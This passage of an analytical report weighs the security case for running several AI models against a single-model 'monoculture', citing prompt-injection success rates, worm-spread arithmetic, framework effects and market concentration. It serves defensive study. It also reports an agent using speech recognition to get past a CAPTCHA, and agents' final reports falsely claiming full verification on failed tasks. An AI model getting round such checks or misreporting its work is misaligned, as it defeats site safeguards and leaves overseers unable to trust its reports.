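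OX Security estimates that the affected code has been downloaded 150 million times and that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. These are upper limits from a company that sells protection, and many of the installations may give outsiders no way to supply a command. The ten vulnerabilities in its table are firmer evidence of wide reach because they affect separately built products, including LiteLLM, the code editor Windsurf and the agent framework Agent Zero. OX Security lists three of the ten as patched.

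Anthropic declined to change the shared code. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes its reply that the design "does represent a secure default", and Anthropic held that each developer was responsible for checking the input. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy takes a similar position. It notes that a malicious tool server can already run code because someone started it, and warns that the connection "is not a sandbox".

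Anthropic's position is sound for a programmer who sets up tools on a personal laptop. It is weaker for a server that accepts configurations from other people, and ten vulnerabilities suggest that developers often miss the difference. OX Security wanted a list of permitted commands in the shared code, which would have protected every product that updated. Instead, every product inherited the risk and needed its own repair. The 2007 Air Force workshop had also noted that when software is uniform, experts can secure everyone by securing one thing.

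LiteLLM's fix, in version 1.83.6 and the stable release 1.83.7, allows only seven launch programs by default and checks the command again before running it. It also lets only administrators use the pages for testing a new tool, which matters because several of the seven programs can run almost any code.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* describes a closely related flaw that let anyone with a LiteLLM key, however limited, run commands through those test pages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were exploiting it, although LiteLLM had released a fix in April.

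The choice of model made no difference to either LiteLLM flaw, because the attacker dealt directly with the gateway. It could matter for Windsurf, where OX Security found that a prompt injection could lead to command execution without the user clicking anything. A model that ignored the injected text would probably have stopped that attack. Rewriting the software in another programming language would help less than it seems, because, according to the MCP project's policy, many flaws come from patterns that its libraries in different languages share.

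### The cloud host

The agents, the gateway and perhaps some of the models run in the same cloud account. An attacker who controls that account can read stored files, copy keys and switch machines off, whatever models the agents use. Shriki describes a chain of flaws that lets an attacker start at LiteLLM's login and end up stealing cloud credentials.

Accidents matter as much as attacks. The large cloud companies sell access to models from several developers, so an office that buys three models through one company can lose them all in one outage. Using different models protects against such an outage only if at least one runs somewhere else and the agents can reach it without the failed host.

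### Models with a common parent

Models can also share weaknesses that they acquired in training. The most closely related are those that different companies have fine-tuned from the same open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also links models. DeepSeek, for example, trained versions of Qwen and Llama on its own model's outputs. Models with neither link may still have learned from much of the same data.

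Nobody has a reliable count of how many deployed models are related in these ways. People who publish a fine-tuned open model often name its base, but they don't have to, and developers of closed models seldom describe their training data in detail. The Mercor breach revealed one link that a list of model names would not show. Fortune names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers, so three competing developers may have trained models with help from the same pool of experts. That link is much weaker than a shared base model.

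Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer. This also suggests widespread overlap, though badly written questions may explain part of the agreement.

### Testing whether two models are related

If both models have open weights, researchers can compare their internal representations directly. The similarity measure in Gupta and colleagues' work on transfer separated fine-tuned versions of one Llama model from independently developed models, with a gap wide enough to show in most cases whether two models are related by fine-tuning. The comparison would probably miss distillation, because a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs should still have internal representations like those of other Qwen models, even if it has learned to answer like DeepSeek.

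For closed models, a company can only compare answers. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about seven percentage points. To distinguish a difference that small from chance by three standard errors, the company would need about 450 questions that both models got wrong, or a test of 4,500 questions if both fail on one in ten. Agreement also varies among unrelated pairs, so the company would need several of them for comparison.

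Attacks tuned to one model provide a third kind of evidence that models are related. Hofer and colleagues' near-gibberish strings, developed on a small Qwen model, worked far more often on larger Qwen models than on models from other families. A high transfer rate for such strings suggests that two models are related. Two models may still be vulnerable to the same attacks if the rate is low, because attacks written in ordinary language often work on models with no known connection.

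### Listing what a system's agents have in common

A company can make such a list in five steps.

1. For each agent, record the exact model version, framework, gateway, tools, skills and cloud account.
2. Add the software that these parts install automatically, which is how LiteLLM reached FutureSearch's laptop.
3. Look up each model's stated base and training sources, and test any pair whose history is unclear.
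4. Count how many agents depend on each item.
5. For each item, ask what an attacker who controlled it could do, and whether a model could prevent this by refusing.

Suppose an office has 100 agents on one framework and one gateway. Fifty run model A, 30 run model B and 20 run model C. Three different companies sell the models, but step 3 shows that B and C are fine-tuned from the same base model.

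| Shared item | Agents that depend on it | What an attacker could do | Would a different model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | Take over its agents with one text | Yes |
| Base of B and C | 50 | Take over both models' agents with one text | Yes, if it has another base |
| Document-reading skill | 60 | Plant instructions or run code | Against instructions only |
| Framework | 100 | Keep a payload in startup files | Partly |
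| Tool-protocol code | 100 | Run commands on the host | Rarely |
| Gateway | 100 | Read and alter all traffic, steal keys | No |
| Cloud account | 100 | Copy or shut down everything | No |

The counts help in deciding what to fix first. Suppose A and the shared base each have a 10% chance per year of a flaw that takes over every agent built on them, the gateway has a 5% chance per year of a compromise that takes over all 100 agents, and the three risks are independent. The chance of losing all 100 agents is then about 6.0% a year. Replacing C with an unrelated model that has the same 10% risk lowers that chance to 5.1%. Halving the gateway's risk instead lowers it to 3.5%.

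## What running several models costs

Replacing model C with an unrelated one lowers the office's risk only if the new model can do C's work, fits the surrounding software, and passes its own safety tests. Researchers have measured several of these costs, and some are large enough that the same money might buy more protection elsewhere.

### Weaker work on hard tasks

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models in several agent frameworks on three sets of tasks. TUA-Bench covers general command-line work, ALE-CLI covers professional workflows, and Terminal-Bench 4 contains hard command-line tasks. The table gives each model's average score in the framework that suited it best.

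| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 54% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 52% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 55% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 51% | 10% |

The best and worst models are six or seven points apart on the first two sets and 51 points apart on the third. A company could therefore spread routine work over all five models with little drop in its average score. If it spread its hardest tasks evenly, its average score would fall from 60% to about 40%. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are close substitutes on those tasks. They differ by two tasks out of 63, and the researchers counted only one run per task, so the difference could easily be chance.

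### Weaker resistance to injection

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested prompt injection on seven models. Older tests usually use injections unrelated to the agent's task, which are easy to recognise as attacks. Gong and colleagues added injections meant to produce a nearly correct result with one harmful or false detail, such as an announcement that gives a workshop's starting time as 11 a.m. instead of 10 a.m. They used the same injections on every model and counted an injection as successful if at least one of three attempts worked.

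| Model | Unrelated goal, AgentDojo tasks | False detail, AgentDojo tasks | False detail, AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 35.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 32.0% |

The seventh model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was specially trained to resist injection but still accepted false details in 21.5% of the AgentDojo cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol and the DeepSeek model, which ran with reasoning off, while Claude, Gemini, Kimi and GLM ran with reasoning set to low.

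An office that moved half its agents from Claude Opus 5 to GLM-5.3 would raise its average injection rate on AgentDojo from 7.5% to about 18%, and its score on the hardest tasks would fall from 57% to 50%. With Kimi K3 instead, the injection rate would rise only to 12%, but the score would fall to 43%. As with the OpenClaw worm, each agent moved to a weaker model raises the population's average susceptibility.

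*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) found similar gaps when an attacking model tried to manipulate personal agents through social engineering. The attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack in their competition, so a company cannot infer one from the other.

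How the models rank also depends on the attack. When Gong and colleagues tested language tasks such as summarising documents, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted the fewest false details, at 9.6% compared with 19.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two models had nearly the same results on harmful requests. A second model that is weaker on average may therefore be better for some jobs.

A low attack success rate can also hide a drop in usefulness. *INFUSE* (2026) measured injection success at 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Haiku's usefulness score on its legitimate tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when injections were present. An attacker could therefore disrupt an office without taking over any of its agents.

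### Frameworks that suit one model and not another

A company that adds a second model will probably want to run it in the framework it already has, but Li and colleagues show that this can lower the second model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in the OpenHands framework but 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI.

Suppose an office runs all its agents on GPT-6 Astra in the PI framework, then moves half of them to Claude Opus 5. If it keeps every agent in PI, its average score falls from 60% to 45%, and the average cost per task rises from $4.66 to $12.47 because Claude cost $20.28 per task in PI. If it runs Claude in OpenHands instead, the average score is about 59%. The office then has two frameworks to maintain and secure, but a flaw in one no longer exposes every agent.

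Much of the difference comes from how a framework handles a model's mistakes. PI sets no time limit on commands. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own, but when Kimi K3 started an image editor in a way that left it waiting for input, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. Another framework, openJiuwen, stopped the same kind of command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout. Kimi then found the cause and finished the task.

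Faulty tool calls cause similar trouble. OpenHands ends a run when an agent repeats a failing action, which happened in 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept asking to edit a file without supplying the new content. The model did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found smaller effects. They ran seven models in three frameworks, then repeated the runs unchanged. Where their data could limit the difference between two frameworks, it was at most 2 to 5 points. Switching frameworks changed about as many results as running the same one again. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another.

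Li and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so some of their smaller differences are probably noise. Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands, for instance, comes from five tasks. But in PI, GPT solved 38 tasks and Claude 19, which is too large a gap to be chance. In both studies, most of the risk came from particular pairings, and a company can find out whether its planned pairing is one of them only by testing it.

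*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) suggests that better engineering can narrow the gap. Some design choices, such as showing the model exactly what an edit changed, help every model family. Others have to match the way each family learned to use tools.

### Prompts that lose their effect

An agent's standing instructions can also work less well on a new model. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for the best prompt for each of several models on a programming test. The best prompt for GPT-5 scored 99.4% on GPT-5 but 68.7% on Llama 3.1 70B, which could reach 79.5% with a prompt of its own. GPT-5 lost only 2.4 points when it used Llama's best prompt. Moving to a stronger model can hide the problem. A prompt developed for GPT-4o scored 92.3% on the stronger o3, which looks like a success unless someone knows that o3 could have reached 98.4% with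 a prompt of its own.

The researchers attribute these losses to differences in the models' training data, how they split text into pieces, and the labels they use to mark who is speaking. Llama 3, for example, marks tool calls with a special label that GPT models lack.

Prompts look more portable in two other studies. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for solving chess puzzles between models in 49 combinations. The prompt helped the new model in 31 cases, harmed it in 16 and made no difference in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4% from moving prompts between models on a test of logical inference. These studies compared the new model's performance using a borrowed prompt with its ordinary performance, while *PromptBridge* compared it with performance using the best prompt found for that model. A borrowed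 prompt may therefore do little harm and still leave much of the model's ability unused.

Security instructions seem to transfer less reliably between models. *AEGIS* (2025) developed a prompt for detecting injection attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, where it caught 84% of them. The same prompt caught 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano, so a prompt that works on one model can fail on another from the same family. A company that copies a successful detection prompt to a cheaper model could believe its agents are protected when they miss most attacks.

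Software can do much of the work of rewriting prompts for different models. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that automated translation matched prompts written by experts with 97% fewer rounds of manual revision. Instructions usually kept their meaning, but rules about output format needed separate work for each provider. Running several models therefore takes less work than it did when engineers had to adjust every prompt by hand, though someone still has to check the results and keep the versions consistent.

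*The Model-Preference Fork* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes how this can fail. One team routes more work to a cheaper model. Another team has tested its prompts only on the original model, and nobody notices that the tests no longer apply. The post contains no measurements, but the mistake is easy to imagine wherever different people manage prompts and spending.

### Tests for every model and every pair

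A single model can need a lot of testing. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas. The prompt injection tests alone cover coding, computer use and web browsing. A customer does not have to repeat all this, but the developer cannot test the model with the customer's own tools, files and permissions.

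Suppose a company has one set of tests for each model and another for each pair of models that exchange messages. If it uses five models that all exchange messages with each other, it has five single-model sets and ten pair sets. When a developer updates one model, the company has to rerun that model's own set and the four pair sets that include it. If each developer releases four updates a year, the company runs 100 sets a year, while a company with one model runs four. In general, *n* models with *u* updates each require *u* × *n*² sets, so doubling the number of models quadruples the number of sets the company runs.

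Limiting where the models interact keeps the testing manageable. An office that uses a second model only for the coordinators between teams needs one set of tests for each model and one for the pair, or 16 test runs a year at the same rate of updates. Automating the tests reduces the labour further, although people still have to investigate failures.

Companies can't safely skip the tests after an update, because a newer model can be worse in some respects. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 stronger than its predecessor on most measures of capability but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's robustness score for prompt injection fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which would correspond to a rise in attack success rate from 0.2% to 3.7%.

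Small changes in an average can matter too. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) replaced the model underneath an agent and measured how often the agent still followed its rules under pressure. Compliance ranged from 93.8% on GLM to 97.1% on Gemma, so the agent broke its rules about twice as often on GLM.

Tests also need to include the framework. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached a web page with a check meant to block automated visitors. In both PI and DeepSeek's framework, it stopped and asked the user to complete the check. It did the same in openJiuwen at first, but that framework sent an automatic instruction to continue, and the model then used speech recognition to get past the check. A safety test in either of the other frameworks would have missed this.

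### Logs, investigations and outside evaluators

After an incident, investigators need to know which model took each step. This can be unclear even when an office's staff think it runs only one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, which refused about 35% of the tasks in one agent benchmark. On those tasks, the service switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry but not in the response. One evaluator published scores that combined the two models' results, and another published scores both with and without Opus 4.8's answers.

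An office that uses several providers' models makes this problem worse because each provider has its own log format, model names and rules for switching. Li and colleagues reached all five models through one gateway, and had to restrict each model to its developer's own service and turn off automatic substitution. A company that wants a reliable record would need to do the same, or at least log the exact model version at every step.

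Investigators also have to separate the model's part in a failure from the framework's. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the framework can reverse the ranking of models within a single benchmark. To find the cause of an incident, an investigator may have to replay it with a different model in the same framework, then with the original model in a different framework. With five models and four frameworks, there are 20 possible combinations.

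The agents' own reports are a poor substitute for checking their work. Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in openJiuwen. The agent had left a final report in 35 of them, and all 35 reports stated that it had verified every requirement.

Some monitoring tools also have to change with the model. Certain monitors look for signs of trouble in a model's internal numbers, and they lose accuracy when used on another model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) develops ways to reduce that loss. Companies can use these monitors only on models whose internal numbers they can access, which rules out most closed models.

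Outside evaluators face similar difficulties when they compare models for a customer. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported attack success rates in four settings against an attacker that adapted to the model's responses, while OpenAI gave one robustness score against known attacks. Google and Meta gave no figure in their model documentation. Evaluators therefore cannot tell which model is safer by comparing Anthropic's 31.5% for attacks on browser agents with OpenAI's 0.963. A developer's own comparisons may have the same problem, since Anthropic says it generally takes rivals' figures from their publications or from public leaderboards.

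Different tests of the same model can give very different results. OpenAI measured a 3.77% success rate for indirect injection on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Gong and colleagues measured 32.4% on the same model, using their false details and allowing three attempts. A company choosing between five models would have to pay to run the same test on all of them or accept that it does not know how they compare.

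### Contracts, keys and data

Every additional provider brings another contract, another set of access keys and another organisation handling the company's data. The company has to check how long each provider keeps messages, where it stores them, whether it trains on them and how quickly it reports a breach. If an employee leaves or a key leaks, the company has to change the keys at every provider.

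Using several providers can increase the risk of a company's data being exposed. Suppose each provider has a 2% chance per year of a breach, independently of the others. With five providers, the chance of at least one breach is 9.6%. If each handles a separate fifth of the company's records, the average amount exposed is the same as with one provider. But agents that work together send each other documents, so all five providers may end up with copies of the same records. Those records would then be nearly five times as likely to be exposed as they would be with one provider.

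A company can avoid some of this by getting several models from one cloud host under one contract, though the host is then a shared point of failure. It can also do so by running open models on its own machines, which requires hardware and staff.

### Fixing one model or five

A monoculture is easier to repair. When the developer releases a version that resists a new attack, a company can test it once and switch every agent to it. A company that runs five models depends on five developers, who may learn of the attack at different times. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open models. Only the British and American government AI institutes received the full set. A developer would therefore not automatically have learned of an attack on a rival's closed model, even though many of those attacks also worked on other models.

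Suppose an attack works on all five models, and their developers take one, two, three, four and ten weeks to fix it. An office of 100 agents split evenly among the models would accumulate 400 agent-weeks of exposure. A single-model office would accumulate 100 with the fastest developer and 1,000 with the slowest. The mixture has the same exposure as a single model fixed in the average time of four weeks, but the attacker has ten weeks to find a vulnerable agent.

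The mixed office does have one advantage here, because after the first week it could move agents from the other four models to the one that has a fix, provided it has already tested that model in their jobs. If a single-model office's developer is slow to release a fix, the office has no other model to switch to.

Updates can also introduce weaknesses, as the fall in OpenAI's robustness score shows, so a single-model office still needs staged releases like CrowdStrike's.

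### Choosing alike and choosing differently

Some work goes better when agents think alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, April 2026) measured how well language models coordinate without communicating. The researchers asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. One group could give any valid answer, a second earned a reward only for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third only for giving a different answer from their partner's.

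The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Language models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. They adjusted to the task, choosing 1 only 5.8% of the time when free to name any number but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. When they had to differ, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but copies of the same model tended to pick the same obscure answer.

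Models varied widely in how well they could match or differ from a copy of themselves when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer as its copy 85% of the time when asked to match and only 12% of the time when asked to differ. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when told to differ. The data are from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

Uniformity helps when agents have to guess what another agent will do. Two copies of a model are more likely to save a report under the same name, choose the same date format or look for a missing file in the same folder. Uniformity hurts when agents should spread out, for instance when they search for different bugs or pick jobs from a shared list. Moving from one model to two reduces matching by 19 percentage points and clashes by 18.

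Agents in an office can usually avoid this trade-off. The agents in the experiment could not communicate, but in an office a coordinator can tell each agent which file name to use and which job to take. Choosing at random also helps. Ballestero and colleagues prove that an agent choosing uniformly at random from *n* options clashes with its partner 1/*n* of the time, whatever the partner does. Models are poor at choosing randomly, but ordinary software does it well. Two agents that use such software to choose among ten jobs clash 10% of the time, even if they run the same model.

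Giving copies of a single model different personas also reduced agreement, as did raising the temperature, which makes word choices more random. But both changes made it harder for the copies to match answers when they were trying to. Asking a model to write a long list of answers and then pick one at random reduced clashes. Telling it that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average.

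### Cheaper protections for the same money

A company that can't pay for everything has to compare a second model with simpler measures. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends limits that an agent cannot override whatever it reads, such as sandboxes, restrictions on files and tools, and control over outgoing connections. It also describes a rule that no agent should combine three abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with the outside. Under this rule, a mail agent that reads strangers' messages could send mail only to approved recipients. An injection might still take over the agent, but could not make it mail the inbox to an attacker.

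The table makes a rough comparison using the earlier example of a fast worm, in which each infected agent contacts five others before the company cleans it. It assumes that half the agents run a second model, on which the payload works half as well. It also assumes that the strictest written rules in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which cut the tested worm's overall success from 65% to 37%, would reduce the payload's success rate in the same proportion.

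| Protection | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 4.20 |
| Second model for half the agents | 3.15 |
| Strict written rules | 2.39 |
| Two contacts per round instead of five | 1.68 |
| Rules and fewer contacts | 0.96 |
| Rules, fewer contacts and a second model | 0.72 |

Either of the cheaper measures reduces the spread more than the second model does, and together they bring the outbreak just below the level at which it can sustain itself. The second model then adds a margin of safety. These figures rest on the untested assumption that the effects multiply. An attacker could also write a worm that gets around the rules, though fewer contacts would still slow it.

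Sandboxing completely stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm, and it makes a second model unnecessary against payloads that survive in startup files. A second model might still help against hostile instructions that an agent obeys before the session ends, or where agents need to keep memories.

Limits on connections and permissions make diversity unnecessary against some attacks and more useful against others. If no agent that reads outside mail can send money, the company does not need two models to protect its payments from a hostile email. Where agents do have to communicate, having fewer links lets the company put a different model at each one without changing the rest of the office. These restrictions cost little to set up, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they make agents less useful.

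Warnings and diversity work less well as substitutes for each other. Both depend on some model refusing to follow the text, and a text that looks like routine work may get past both. A second model adds protection to a warning if it refuses texts that the first model accepts, but it can weaken the protection if nobody retests the warning, as the *AEGIS* results suggest.

Giving one model varied instructions costs the least and probably protects the least. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used ten prompts to make one small model's creative answers more varied, but it measured variety and novelty, not resistance to attack. A company could reasonably use varied instructions to get more ideas from its agents, but Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests suggest they are a poor substitute for a second model as a reviewer.

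## Few suppliers and who bears the shared risk

A company that accepts the costs of running several models still has a limited choice, because a few developers supply most of the models that businesses use. Each buyer also has good reasons to choose the same model as everyone else. When a shared model fails, part of the loss falls on customers, trading partners and insurers who had no say in the choice.

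### Market shares

Nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same few providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. The published figures measure related things, such as chatbot visits or business spending on models.

Web analytics companies have the least stake in which chatbot ranks first. Statcounter (2026) counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites, and ChatGPT accounted for 78% of them in March 2026. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) put its share at 77% in April. By September it had risen to 80.5%, according to Statcounter figures cited in Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026). Visits to the chatbots themselves are less concentrated. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of these fell from about 76% to 53%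 in a year. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), from the marketing agency Momentic, gives October shares of 56.6% for ChatGPT, 24.7% for Gemini and 11.7% for Claude.

These figures mostly reflect people chatting, while companies usually pay for the models behind their agents, so spending surveys are more relevant. However, investors in the model developers run the best-known surveys. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic first in mid-2025, with 32% of business use against OpenAI's 25%, and AI CERTS's *Evolving LLM Market* notes that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

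### The effective number of suppliers

Economists summarise market shares by squaring each one and adding the squares. One divided by that sum is the effective number of suppliers. Two suppliers with equal shares count as 2, but two with 80% and 20% of the market count as only about 1.5.

| What the shares measure | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Visits sent on by chatbots, September 2026 | 80.5% | 1.5 |
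| Visits to seven chatbots, October 2026 | 56.6% | 2.5 |
| Large companies' spending, their own forecast for 2026 | 53% | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Business spending on model access, December 2025 | 40% | 3.4 to 3.6 |

The last two rows give ranges because the surveys group the smallest suppliers together. The last row uses Menlo's figures as Kohli reports them. By any of these measures, the market is as concentrated as one with fewer than four suppliers of equal size.

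These numbers understate the risk from a deliberate attack. They apply when the affected supplier is picked at random in proportion to its size, but an attacker can pick the largest. If agents across the economy contacted each other at random and a payload worked only on one supplier's models, its reproduction number would be the monoculture's figure multiplied by that supplier's share of agents. The fast worm in the earlier example has a reproduction number of 4.20 in a monoculture, so a version written for a supplier with 40% of agents would have a reproduction number of 1.68 and would still spread. The worm would die out whichever supplier it targeted only if no supplier had more than about 24% of agents, which requires at least five suppliers of similar size. Any transfer of the payload between suppliers' models would raise that requirement.

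Real agents mostly exchange messages inside their own company, so the mix of models within a company matters more than the mix across the economy. Many companies already buy from more than one developer. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. But a company that gives one model to its programmers and another to its sales staff still has a monoculture within each group.

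### What open models add

Data on the market share of open-weight models is poor. The Pulse by 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*, an undated newsletter, puts it at 12% of business use, including 8% for Meta's models and only 1% for Chinese ones. If that share doubled to 24%, split evenly among four unrelated families, and the shares of the three leaders in Menlo's figures shrank proportionally, the effective number would rise from about 3.6 to 4.5.

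Open models also give buyers a kind of independence that the effective number doesn't measure. Any company with suitable machines can run one, so no developer can withdraw or change it overnight, and several hosts can sell access to the same model. This protects buyers against a supplier's outage or a bad update, but not against a text that takes over the model, because every host's copy has the same weakness.

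### Limits that more suppliers cannot remove

Suppliers may be separate companies whose models still make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for a market of *N* trading agents. If each agent's errors have variance σ² and any two agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

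Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Kohli applies the same idea to suppliers of unequal size. The effective concentration is ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*, where *H* is the sum of squared shares and ρ is the correlation between different suppliers' models. This has the same form as the earlier outbreak formula, with correlation in place of transfer.

Kohli sets ρ at 0.48 and assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' opinions comes from their individual clients. With the September chatbot shares, millions of agents amount to about 2.0 independent investors. With the business spending shares, the figure is 2.7, and with an unlimited number of equal suppliers it reaches only 3.5. These figures concern opinions about investments, so they don't measure how many models resist an attack independently.

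One supplier might instead sell several models designed to fail differently. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied this for simple yes-or-no classifiers trained on one set of data. Some errors come from random choices in training, and retraining with new random choices can remove them. Others come from gaps in the data, which all the versions share. If a certain kind of case occurs once in 10,000, a training set of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none, and then all the versions may fail on it. With 50,000 cases the chance falls to 0.7%. If developers all lack examples of a new kind of injection, buying from more of them will not fill that gap.

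### How a more accurate system can leave everyone worse off

Buyers also have an incentive to converge. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can each gain by adopting a more accurate system and still both end up worse off. In their model, each firm hires one person from the same list of candidates, using either its own ranking or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the best remaining candidate in the ranking it uses.

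This example uses one of their standard models of ranking errors. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. Each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for the firms' own rankings and by 2.2 for the algorithm's. The firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
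|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The table shows the average value of the person the firm hires. The firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 61.9. They would have got 62.1 if both had kept their own rankings.

The firm that chooses first gains about 2.5 points from the algorithm. The firm that chooses second loses about 2.7 points, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate in the ranking both firms use, leaving it with the second. An independent ranking would have given it a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

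The loss here is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better. With a factor of 3 instead of 2.2, both firms get 65.4. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated a loss of about 4% in one example with two firms, and in another with three firms the average value fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit for the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there.

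Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the wider case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. They accept that several independent algorithms can bring more information to a market than one equally good algorithm. But a supplier could combine those algorithms into one product that does at least as well, if combining them proves practical.

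*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, 2026) provides evidence from real hiring algorithms for the concern about applicants. The study worked out what would have happened if applicants had applied for every position, and found that they would need to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them.

### Which of these assumptions apply to attacks

The hiring model's account of the buyer's choice applies best to AI agents. A company compares language models by how well they do its own work and has little reason to consider how many others have chosen the same one. The assumption that alternatives are independent applies less well, because a company's alternative to the leading model is usually another language model with some of the same weaknesses.

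The hiring model has no attacker, and its firms lose because they compete for the same candidates. Two offices that run the same AI model do not compete for safety in this way, so the theorem does not prove that companies will suffer more attacks if they converge on one model. Hedden and Raghavan's reassurance about a fixed number of jobs doesn't carry over either, because a payload taking over one office does not protect another.

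Attacks give companies two more reasons to spend too little on model diversity. The first is that some of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a second model costs a company $100,000 a year, prevents $60,000 of its own expected losses and prevents another $80,000 of losses among its customers and suppliers. The company will not buy it, even though the total benefit of $140,000 exceeds the cost. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive this result in a formal model, where companies that can infect each other spend too little on prevention and the shortfall grows with how far an infection can spread.

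The other reason is that a popular model is a more profitable target. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attack that costs the same however many agents it hits but earns more with each one. If such an attack costs $1 million to develop and earns $10,000 per office, it is profitable once more than 100 offices run the model. If 1,000 offices split evenly over five models, with 200 offices each, all five are still worth attacking. Removing the profit would take ten models, or more if attacks transfer between them. Each company that joins the most popular model makes it a slightly more profitable target, which adds to the risk for the companies already using it.

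### What insurers can and cannot cover

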